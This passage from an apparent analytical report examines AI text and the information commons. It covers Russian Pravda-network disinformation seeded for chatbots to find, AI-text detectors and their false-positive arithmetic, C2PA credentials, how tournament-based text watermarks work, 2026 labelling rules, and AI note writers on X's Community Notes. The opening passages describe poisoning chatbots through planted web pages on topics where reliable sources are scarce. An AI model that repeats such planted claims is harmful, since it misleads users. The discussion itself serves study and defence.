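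Tests of its influence have produced very different results. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, reported that about 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. NewsGuard had asked about claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its questions were leading or written to produce false answers, so its result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what a typical user sees. Companies have since replaced the models used in both tests.

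Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only the sites that invented it. If they are right, under-provision is part of the problem, because planted text has more influence where people have written little else.

A company can immediately block a site from its chatbot's search results, but a claim the chatbot learned in training may persist until the company changes the model. An answer that cites a Pravda page shows that the search returned a bad source, but it doesn't show that the Pravda network has changed the model.

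Hardin's herdsman damages the pasture as a side effect of raising cattle to sell, and he would gladly use one that never wore out. A propagandist wants people to believe a false claim, so the damage is the purpose. Making honest publishing cheaper won't tempt the propagandist to stop, nor will an agreement to protect the commons for everyone's benefit. A quota or fee may still raise the cost of the campaign, but a government can afford fees that would deter an ordinary website owner.

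Dolezal and colleagues think that money explains most of the growth in AI text, and recommend studying it separately from hostile campaigns. The share of AI text on the web is a poor measure of the danger from propaganda, because a few hundred pages on a neglected topic would hardly change that share but might dominate what a chatbot finds.

### The old text is still there

Posting AI text doesn't erase what people wrote before, so that part of the commons is still intact for developers who need older material. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading AI companies already hold large collections of older human text. Anyone can also use Common Crawl's snapshots from before ChatGPT, which are old enough that hardly any of their text could have come from a chatbot.

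Newer text is harder to sort because human writing about recent events, new software or changing slang is mixed with AI text, and the pages often don't show when they were written. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of the pages it sampled. The date a page first appears in an archive doesn't settle the question, since a page first archived in 2026 could have been written a decade earlier.

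*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports error rates for the detector Open Pangram. It caught about 73% of fully AI-written English text in tests on unfamiliar data, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. At these rates, a developer who used it to filter 1,000 new pages, 330 of them AI-written, would remove about 239 AI pages and 30 human ones. This would reduce the AI share from 33% to about 12%.

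Filtering works less well in other languages, where the same detector misses most AI text. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that combined English with another language. A developer who relied on it would keep much of the AI text in some languages and discard a large share of human writing from bilingual communities, including rare material that filtering is meant to protect.

AI text therefore uses up an easy way of knowing that a person wrote something. Before 2022, a developer could assume without checking that a person had written almost any fluent page. Marking text at its source could restore some of that knowledge for new writing if enough people used the marks honestly.

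## Provenance marks: can trust in origin be a commons?

Provenance is evidence of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. Readers can get it in three main ways. A publisher or a program can attach a signed record to a file. An AI system can leave a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in its choice of words. Or someone can examine a finished text for signs of AI writing, without help from whoever produced it.

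### Signed records

The best-known standard for signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Each record, called a Content Credential, has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the content, such as that a program created or edited it. A claim connects these statements to the signer, and a digital signature reveals any tampering. Every record must include an assertion that ties it to the content, usually through a hash, a short code computed from the file. If someone changes a single word of a signed article, the code no longer matches and the record becomes invalid.

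The reader's software also checks whether the signer has a certificate from an authority on C2PA's trust list. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust decisions depend on the signer's identity. A valid credential therefore shows that a particular signer vouched for exactly this content and this history. It doesn't show that the history is complete, because people can modify a file without updating its record.

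Signed records suit photographs and PDFs better than plain text, because copied text often loses its record. The latest version of the C2PA standard defines three ways to attach credentials to text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

### A pattern in the choice of words

A watermark is part of the text, so copying the text also copies the watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving each possible token a probability. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and either "overcast" or "grey" would fit next. The software normally picks between them with a random number. Watermarking replaces that number with one that depends on a secret key.

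Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method, as *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes it, runs a small tournament for each token:

1. The software combines the secret key with the preceding text to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a hidden score for each round, typically 0 or 1.
3. The software draws a group of candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
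4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round wins, and chance decides ties.
5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 50%, and that the tournament has one round with two candidates (invented numbers). Half the time both candidates are the same word and the scores make no difference. Otherwise the higher score wins. The four possible pairs of scores are equally likely:

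| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **0.625** |

Across many seeds, "overcast" still wins half the time. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates a theorem that each word's overall chance of winning stays the same for any set of probabilities and any number of rounds. But the average score of the chosen words rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and anyone with the key can recompute the scores and detect the increase.

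The theorem is relevant to a dispute that followed Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, in which critics argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). According to Anthropic, Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers and found no significant difference.

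### How much text a watermark needs

One high score proves nothing, since half of all words would have one by chance. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a standard test for deciding when there are too many. If a text contains *N* scores that add up to *S*, the test computes

*Z* = (*S* − *N*μ) / (σ√*N*)

where μ is the average score in unmarked text and σ is its standard deviation. Both are 0.5 in the example. The larger *Z* is, the less likely it is that chance produced the pattern. If the software flags a text only when *Z* is high enough to limit false alarms to about 1%, the example gives these results:

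| Choices between "overcast" and "grey" | Expected *Z* for marked text | Share of marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | About half |
| 400 | 5 | More than 99% |

More rounds in the tournament provide more evidence per word, but detection still depends on the length of the text and on how many words could plausibly come next at each point. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the watermark has no choice to influence there. Code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark than essays. The mark also weakens as people rewrite the text.

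A watermark shows only that a particular company's AI was probably involved. Other companies' systems use different keys, and many models don't watermark their text. The test also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release drafted by a person could acquire an AI signature if Claude cleaned it up or translated it. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word, but correcting only the punctuation usually makes too few changes for the test to detect.

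### Detectors and false accusations

After-the-fact detectors such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing that are more common in AI text. They use no watermark key, so they can examine text from any model, including those without a watermark. How far to trust a flag depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 150 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, it flags 135 of them and 8 or 9 of the 850 human texts, so 94% of its flags are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 of the 990 human texts, so only 48% of its flags are correct, even though its error rates are unchanged.

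In general, if a share *q* of texts are AI-written, and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of correct flags is

*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

At the rates that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports for Open Pangram (73% of AI text caught, 4.5% of older English pages wrongly flagged), flags are much less reliable:

| Share of texts that are AI-written | Correct flags, invented detector | Correct flags at Open Pangram's rates |
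|---|---|---|
| 15% | 94% | 74% |
| 1% | 48% | 14% |

The same detector can therefore be accurate enough to measure AI text on the web but far too inaccurate to accuse a student in a class where almost nobody cheats. For 94% of its flags to be correct when 1% of texts are AI-written, the hypothetical detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,700 human-written texts.

Watermark tests also produce false alarms, but a person who writes like a chatbot runs no greater risk than anyone else, because the hidden scores have nothing to do with style. A detector that judges phrasing, by contrast, may accuse the same person repeatedly. Some watermark systems lose part of this advantage by adding a trained detector. *TextSeal* found that SynthID-Text's trained detector became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, and favors a fixed statistical test because a false positive can amount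 to a wrongful accusation.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to put detectable, machine-readable marks on its output. Systems already on the market on that date had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. The guidelines exempt standard editing, such as correcting spelling (European Commission, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

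A second duty falls on organizations that use AI to publish, which must disclose deepfakes and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The rule for text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says a cursory check is not enough, and any significant change by AI after the editor's approval cancels the exception. A publisher can therefore avoid the label by giving the text human attention, which a knowledge commons needs from its contributors anyway.

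The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply with the law. It requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most images, audio, video and documents. Plain text can't carry metadata in the usual way, so it needs only a watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) don't need one. Companies must offer a free way to check for their marks, but they may restrict the check for text watermarks to approved users, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because results for text are less reliable. Detectors that judge style are optional because the code's drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

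China's rules on labeling AI content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, put more weight on what readers see. They require visible labels on AI text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in file metadata, which online platforms must check for. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to include hidden marks and offer a free tool for detecting them. A 2025 amendment moved its starting date to August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50.

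### Who has adopted the marks?

The EU code had 266 signatories by November 18, 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. Article 50 binds providers in the EU market whether or not they sign, but those that don't sign have to show separately that their methods are adequate.

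A signature is a promise and doesn't show how much text carries a mark. Anthropic gives more detail in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. All the Claude models listed there now support text watermarks, including several from before the law took effect. Only eligible organizations and some business customers can check for these watermarks, so an ordinary reader who suspects that Claude wrote an article has no way to check.

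A missing mark is weak evidence that a human wrote the text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 1,000 texts are AI-written and that the reader's software can find a mark on 400 of those 500. Of the 600 texts without a detectable mark, 100 are AI-written, or one in six. If the software could find marks on only 100 of the AI texts, 400 of the remaining 900 texts would be AI-written, or about 44%, which is hardly better than the original 50%.

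### How readers respond to labels

Visible labels make people trust text less, even when it is accurate. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labeling a headline false had three times the effect. Participants apparently assumed that the AI had written the whole article without supervision.

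The online survey used single headlines, and readers may respond differently once they see labels every day. But the result agrees with a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, which Uuk reports from POLITICO, that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

Labels that lower trust in accurate text put honest publishers at a disadvantage. Suppose two websites publish equally good articles drafted by AI, and one discloses this and loses readers while the other stays silent and keeps them. Voluntary labeling would then be the kind of appeal to conscience that Hardin distrusted. A legal duty to label removes the silent site's advantage only if regulators can detect unlabeled AI text, which is one reason to have hidden marks as well as visible labels.

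### Trust in a mark as the shared resource

Reading a mark is non-rival, since one person's check leaves the mark intact for the next. But the mark's reliability can deteriorate, just as fake footnotes weaken the cues that Levy describes.

Suppose 100 publishers use a mark that means "a person wrote this and an editor checked it". One of them puts it on an unchecked AI article and saves 10 in wages. When readers find out, they trust the mark less, and the 100 publishers together lose 50, shared equally (all numbers are invented). The cheat bears 0.5 of that loss and gains 9.5 overall, while the other publishers lose 49.5 between them. This meets the condition for a tragedy in the herdsman's sum, because the damage of 50 is greater than the gain of 10 but less than 100 times the gain. A careless publisher who puts the mark on everything does the same harm without meaning to deceive anyone.

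The pollution version of Hardin's model fits trust in provenance marks better than the grazing version. Every cow in a pasture eats grass, but an honest use of a mark takes nothing away from other publishers. It may help them, because readers are more likely to learn what a mark means if they see it often. Only false and careless uses do damage. For an "AI" label such as the EU's optional icon, the harmful act is leaving it off AI-generated text, which leads readers to trust unlabeled text more than they should.

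But the calculation assumes that readers blame the mark. If they blame the publisher, the cheat bears most of the loss and the tragedy disappears. Signed records let readers do this because they name the signer, and C2PA recommends checking whether the authority has revoked the signer's certificate. If the software shows readers the signer's name, each publisher has its own reputation to protect, as newspapers always have. But if readers see only an icon, all the publishers share one reputation, which any of them can damage for the rest.

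The company that holds a watermark's key has reason to keep its test reliable, since it can lose customers and face fines if it doesn't. But tests that are reliable individually can be unreliable when used together. The press standards body IPTC (2026) notes that anyone who wants to check a text for watermarks must currently try each company's system in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 such systems, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one flags a human text is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Each new system therefore raises the risk of a false accusation for every human writer, even if every company acts honestly.

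The code requires its signatories to make their watermark detection work together by February 2, 2027. They could, for example, add a public "signpost" to AI content that shows which company's test to use. A checker could then run one test instead of 20, but would still have to run all 20 on text without a signpost.

### Who may sign?

Hardin's pasture was open to everyone, but C2PA decides who joins its system. Companies that make signing software must accept a legal agreement and provide evidence that their products meet its requirements. Certificate authorities must meet C2PA's rules to join the trust list. Since C2PA can exclude people from signing, and an extra member takes little away from the others, signing is closer to a club good than to a commons.

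The C2PA system has entry rules for signers, but anyone with suitable software can read a valid credential. The system is therefore a club for signers and a public good for readers. Hess and Ostrom likewise separated the right to read from the right to contribute. The entry rules also give the system a clear boundary, like those Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

Text watermarks reverse this arrangement. Companies apply them automatically to everyone's output but restrict who can read them, which makes reading them a club good, at least until the tests improve. The code describes the restriction as temporary and justifies it reasonably, on the grounds that weak results could mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. Still, most of the people who might benefit from trust in these marks can't use them yet.

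The club also disadvantages outsiders. C2PA says its program is open to the public, but a lone blogger is less likely than a large newspaper to have software that signs text. If signatures become common, readers may start to expect them.

### Writers without a mark

Honest signatures can make honest writers who don't sign look worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people wrote 500 of 1,000 articles, AI wrote the other 500, and nobody signs. Then 300 of the human authors start signing their work truthfully, and readers can verify this. Only 200 of the 700 unsigned articles are now by people, so the chance that an unsigned article has a human author falls from 50% to 29%.

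The remaining 200 writers have done nothing different, but they now face more suspicion. Some will start signing to escape it, which makes readers more suspicious of the rest. This is an externality, because the people who sign don't bear the harm. It falls on people who can't sign, perhaps because they write anonymously or use old software. Every signature is true, so this isn't pollution, and the mark works as well as before.

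Marking AI text instead of human text largely avoids this problem. In the earlier example, marking 400 of the 500 AI articles raised the chance that an unmarked article was human from 50% to 83%. Human writers gained without doing anything. This supports placing the duty to mark text on AI companies, as Article 50 does, but marking works only if most AI text carries a mark.

### Origin is not truth

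Even a perfect mark would not show whether a text is true, since a well-known newspaper can sign a false story and a watermarked text can be correct in every detail. C2PA says that its credentials show only whether the information in them is intact and comes from a trusted signer, not whether it is true. Bontcheva and colleagues likewise state that the EU's labels do not indicate whether content is trustworthy.

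Provenance marks help most when someone needs to know where a text came from, as a developer does when looking for human text to train a model. They help much less with judging quality. A reliable mark would have appeared on nearly all of curl's recent vulnerability reports, but the maintainers could not have used it to tell which ones described a real flaw. A watermark on the beetle article could have helped Wikipedia's volunteers find it sooner, but one of them would still have had to read the German and French sources.

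## Fact-checking as shared upkeep

A provenance mark can show where a claim came from, but someone still has to check whether it is true. That check can help millions of readers who did none of the work. In this respect, fact-checking resembles the upkeep of a shared irrigation canal, a kind of commons that Elinor Ostrom studied.

### The water and the canal

Farmers who share a canal have two problems. Water is rival, since what one farmer takes never reaches the fields downstream. The canal also fills with silt, and someone has to clear it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing it takes one farmer work worth 3 and benefits each of ten farmers, including the one who digs, by 1. The group gains 7 overall, but the digger loses 2, so each farmer waits for someone else to do it.

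This reverses Hardin's calculation, in which the herdsman keeps the gain and shares the damage. The digger does all the work but gets only a share of the benefit. If a job takes effort worth *c* and brings a total benefit *b*, shared equally among *N* people, nobody does it alone when *b*/*N* < *c* < *b*, although everyone would be better off if they split the work.

Fact-checking is like clearing silt from a shared canal. If someone shows that a photograph of burning ballots is ten years old, everyone can use the finding without using it up, but the hours spent on it are no longer available for other work. Fact-checking tends to be underfunded because people can benefit from a public check without contributing. New claims keep arriving, as silt does, so the work is never finished.

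### How X chooses which notes to show

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best-known attempt to share this work among volunteers. It began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) describe the entry rules for Community Notes in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. To join, people need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and no record of breaking its rules. They start by rating other people's notes, so they help with the checking before they add notes that others have to check. Their score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't. They can write their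 own notes once the score reaches 5.

A rating of "not helpful" counts as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. As *Community Notes by X* explains, the software models the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as a sum of four terms:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is a baseline that applies to every rating.
- *i*ᵤ is the user's generosity, which is high for someone who finds most notes helpful.
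- *i*ₙ is the note's appeal after the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint. This is its helpfulness score.
- *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ measures how well the user's viewpoint matches the note's. It is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and these viewpoints closely follow political ideology, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

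In an example with invented numbers, 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1. The baseline is 0.3 and everyone's generosity is 0.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the group of 80 | 80 | 64 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the group of 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.5 | 0 |
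| Helpfulness score (*i*ₙ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the smaller one. These match the actual ratings. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but X would show only the bridging note, because a note needs a score of at least 0.4 to appear.

Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, confirmed this threshold using data up to June 2026. A published note can stay visible if its score drops to 0.39. X runs several versions of the algorithm, but the basic one and three variants account for about nine in ten of the notes it publishes.

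The table leaves out a penalty that pulls every score toward zero. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, so it matters most when there are few. If, for illustration, it had the same effect as five extra ratings at the baseline, the bridging note's score after *k* ratings would be 0.5 · *k*/(*k* + 5), which is 0.25 after 5 ratings and reaches 0.4 only after 20. Even a note that both sides like stays hidden until enough people have rated it.

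### Most notes never appear

Mohammadi and colleagues report that X showed the public only 8.3% of notes between January 2021 and January 2025, while another 87.7% remained at "Needs More Ratings". *Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), an October newsletter item written with Alexios Mantzarlis, later put the share still waiting at 88%.

More ratings would not get all of these notes published. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of the waiting notes have fewer than 10 ratings, effectively the minimum for publication. The other 46% have at least 10, so many of them may lack agreement rather than attention. Lack of agreement is a particular problem for political claims. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which reported that users never saw 74% of the accurate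 notes about the 2024 US presidential election.

The notes that do appear are usually good. Medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes on COVID-19 accurate, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. In controlled tests that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, people who saw a note were also 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. Miller and colleagues cite two other estimates, a 46% drop in reposts once a note is attached and a 62% average reduction in the spread of misleading posts.

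But notes often come too late. In the first four years, they took 26 hours on average to appear. One study reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues put the delay at 15 hours, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note halves the remaining spread, it prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Volunteers spot errors much faster than they agree on which corrective replies and notes to trust. Another study in the same review covered more than 2.2 million posts and found that 99.3% of the misleading ones received a debunking reply within two hours.

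### Fewer notes from volunteers

Indicator (2025), a publication about online deception, reported that the number of notes fell 26% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with the same period of 2024, and the number of people writing at least one note a month fell 8.4%. But the number of contributors writing in Japanese rose 8%.

According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, the number of people writing notes each month had leveled off at around 40,000 by the second half of 2024, when the program opened to users worldwide. They count 605,000 active users, including those who only rate notes. But newer writers are less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

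One possible reason is that most contributors never have a note published. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold with those whose note scored just below it. These notes are nearly equal in quality, so a difference in what the newcomers did next would probably be due to publication. Newcomers whose notes were published were an estimated 9.6 percentage points more likely to write again, but the uncertainty range was −3.3 to +23.5 points, so the effect may be zero. Publication can't be the only motive, because the number of contributors fell only to 57% of its usual level when a fault briefly made notes invisible in May 2025.

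### Machines join the crowd

In 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Within a year, AI accounts were writing most of the notes the public sees. The figures below come, in order, from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, Indicator's May count, Miller and colleagues, and DiResta.

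| Period | AI writers counted | Their share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025–March 2026 | 24 accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 8 accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2–29, 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% |
| September 2026 | 6 accounts running the Community Writer | 55% |

Until October, outsiders did not know that X operated the accounts behind most of these notes. Miller and colleagues, who work for X's parent company, say that their Community Writer uses the same interface and has the same limits as anyone else's bot. DiResta replies that X has an advantage because outsiders must pay for the AI models and searches of X that its engineers can use for free. Human raters can reject any note, but X now supplies most of the published text in a program meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company.

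Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on which notes are compared. R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the AI and human notes were on different posts. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

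The AI notes in that experiment were at a disadvantage because X gives bots access to a post only after users have flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more than twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18 for the human notes. Raters of all political leanings gave the AI notes better ratings on average, and the difference was largest among people in the political center.

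### Do AI notes use up the raters' time?

For note writers, the raters' time is like the water in the canal, because every note draws on the same supply. Suppose that volunteers give 1,000 ratings a day and a note needs at least 10 to be published (the numbers are invented, apart from the 10). If the volunteers spread their ratings evenly over 100 notes, each note gets the 10 it needs. If a bot adds another 100 notes and the volunteers still spread their ratings evenly, each note gets 5 and none can be published. Extra notes can therefore prevent other notes from being published, not just delay them, even if the extra notes are all accurate.

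The Community Writer seems to have avoided this so far. In June 2026 it drafted notes for about 240,000 posts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were shown. Software discarded most of the drafts before any volunteer saw them. It also deletes a submitted note if the first few ratings suggest that the note will fail. The Community Writer therefore does much of the sorting itself, whereas curl's maintainers had to deal with people who sent in whatever a chatbot produced.

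The Community Writer produced 52% of the shown notes with 22% of the ratings, while everyone else used almost four times as many ratings per shown note. This makes human writers look more wasteful than they are, because some volunteers write notes arguing that a post needs no correction. X doesn't publish these notes, but they take up ratings and may stop a bad note from appearing.

AI writers still waste some of the raters' time. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months, at a minute and a half per rating. They spent about 6,900 of those hours marking notes as unnecessary, including some that corrected jokes.

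The R Street Institute also values the AI writers' contribution at between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional labor. But this estimate counts all 31,464 notes, including the four in five that X did not show. At the same hourly rate, the 5,673 notes that the public saw are worth between about $104,000 and $625,000. The raters' time, which the institute prices at $15 an hour, comes to $646,500, more than the high estimate for writing those notes.

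Readers have nevertheless gained, as the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% between early September 2025 and late September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. They describe AI writing as adding to human work, since 42% of posts with a published note in June had no note proposed by a human. But a volunteer has no reason to write a note when a bot has already written a good one.

The 86% rise and DiResta's figure for September together suggest that fewer human notes are reaching the public than a year earlier. For every 100 notes shown before the bots arrived, there are now 186. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of them, everyone else wrote about 84. Human notes have therefore fallen by at least 16%, if the two figures are comparable. Volunteers were already writing less in 2025, so the bots may have filled a gap that would have opened anyway. They may also have discouraged people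 from writing.

X has tried to keep volunteers involved in writing notes through Collaborative Notes, which it introduced in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's chatbot Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. Suggesting a change takes less effort than writing a note, but it may also use up time that people would have spent rating other notes.

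### Professionals and the crowd

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped paying professional organizations to check posts in the United States and introduced its own version of Community Notes. The November 2026 midterm elections were the first nationwide vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, concludes that amateurs behave differently from professionals. Some of their notes on politicians' posts did not check a fact.

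The end of Meta's program showed fact-checkers the risk of relying on a single large customer. A platform can stop paying for upkeep whenever it decides the benefit to its own business is too small, even if the public benefits a great deal. Readers are unlikely to replace the money, because they can read published checks for free.

Noual argues that centralized maintenance of knowledge is "not realistic" when people produce information in bulk, that institutional fact-checking is failing to make the web safe, and that Wikipedia shows distributed curation does better. Community Notes supports part of this argument. Its volunteers have written notes in 103 languages, covering more than any newsroom could, and they often reach the same conclusions as professionals.

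But the crowd has not kept pace either, since 88% of its notes are waiting for a verdict. It also relies on professional work. About one note in twenty explicitly cites a fact-checking organization, and the share is higher on sensitive topics, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. If these organizations had to close for lack of money, volunteers and AI writers would both have fewer reliable sources. A crowd can spread findings to more posts than professionals could reach, but someone has to establish those findings first, for example by telephoning the election office.

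Even the writing is less distributed than it was. One company, using six accounts, now writes over half of the notes published on X. It is in practice a central fact-checker, although its notes still need the crowd's approval. Noual's contrast between central and distributed checking does not cover this mixed arrangement.

### Who should clear the canal?

Public money is the usual remedy when everyone benefits from work that few will pay for. The European Union already funds fact-checking organizations through the European Digital Media Observatory. R Street Institute objects that official funding gives governments a way to put pressure on speech. It would rather the money went to statistical agencies. Note writers cited these agencies directly more than 3,500 times in seven months. Funding them keeps officials out of decisions about individual posts, but employment statistics can't refute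 a rumor that a polling station has closed. Multi-year grants that give governments no control over which claims to check would partly answer R Street's objection.

Charging heavy submitters better addresses the shortage of raters' time. X already limits them without money, through a quota for AI writers. The quota depends on a bot's rate, which is its published notes minus its rejected ones, divided by its total. The total leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than 10 ratings. A bot with 15 published and 5 rejected notes out of 100 has a rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500. Like the attention bond, the quota penalizes writers who waste people's time, in this case by letting them submit fewer notes.

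Many irrigation communities go further and require farmers who take more water to do more of the digging. Human contributors to Community Notes have to rate notes before they can write them. AI writers use ratings but can't contribute any, since only humans may rate. Their operators could instead pay a small fee per rating into a fund that rewards raters, with a free allowance for researchers and hobbyists. X would then owe most of the money. However, paying people per rating would give them a reason to click quickly without reading.

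Membership rules protect the system from people who open many accounts, as curl's reporters did. X requires newcomers to earn a good rating score first, which also gives them practice. But the score rewards people for predicting the final verdict, which may teach them to follow the majority even when they have good reason to disagree. The program already has too few raters, and stricter rules would shrink the pool further.

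Automation could enlarge that pool. R Street Institute proposes adding AI raters that represent different political viewpoints, with their ratings counting for less than those of humans. It also wants X to send raters first to notes by writers with good records. It projects that about 6,200 more AI notes would have appeared over seven months if volunteers had rated every AI note that was short of ratings. The projection assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which is doubtful. Favoring established writers would also make it harder for new writers to build a record.

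A more basic weakness of AI raters is that their approval would add little independent evidence if they were trained on the same history as the AI writer. X trains its writing model on what volunteers found helpful in the past, and a rating model trained on that history would tend to approve the same notes, including any that are persuasive but wrong. Software is safer for narrower tasks, such as confirming that a source exists and contains the quoted figure, and Wikipedia's volunteers already use it this way. Even these checks require access to the sources, and DiResta, who built a note writer for the midterms, complains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that many websites are hostile to bots. A site that blocks all automated visitors to keep out AI companies' crawlers also blocks software that could check a claim against its pages.
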